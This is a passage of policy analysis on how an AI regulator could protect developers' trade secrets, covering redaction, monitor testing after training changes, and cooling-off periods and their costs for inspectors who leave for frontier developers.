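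Even a short description of the redacted material can reveal too much. A rival could learn what to try from "a method for shortening the model's reasoning", but not from "a change in how training rewards the model". The supervisor could also require the developer to publish the method after a year or two, when competitors might have found something better. Publication would still destroy any value the secret had left, so the law would have to include this rule before developers submitted their secrets.

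Other developers may be using a similar method without knowing that it weakens monitoring. The supervisor can't explain the problem to them without giving away the secret. It could instead order every developer to test its monitor before and after each major change in training, which would reveal the danger without identifying the method.

### Inspectors who change jobs

A duty of confidentiality is hard to enforce when inspectors can remember trade secrets and repeat them in private. The Trade Secrets Act may not apply to an inspector who has left the government, since it refers to people who are federal officers or employees. A supervisor might therefore make its inspectors wait before joining a developer, since a new job is much easier to detect than a private conversation.

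American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave the government. That rule discourages favourable reports, but it doesn't prevent an examiner from taking secrets to a different bank. The European rules that Uuk cites also mainly address bias. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. To limit leaks, a waiting period for AI inspectors would have to cover jobs at every frontier developer.

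Private evaluators in California would find it difficult to impose a waiting period by contract, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job after they leave. Legislators would probably have to impose it by law.

Paying departing inspectors to wait would cost little. If a supervisor had 30 inspectors, ten left every year and it paid each of them $400,000 to wait, the bill would be $4 million a year. The loss of expertise could matter much more. With ten people always waiting, a quarter of the 40 who knew how to do the job might be idle, and some researchers would refuse to become inspectors. Uuk proposed his grace period for people coming straight from developers because this expertise is scarce.

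A law could reduce the loss by letting former inspectors work at universities, nonprofits or other public bodies during the wait. It could also make the restriction depend on what they had seen. Every inspector might wait a year before joining a company they had examined, to discourage favouritism, but the restriction would cover all developers only for those who had studied a secret training method. If Bennett is right that supervisors will rarely need the training algorithm, the wider restriction would affect only a few people.
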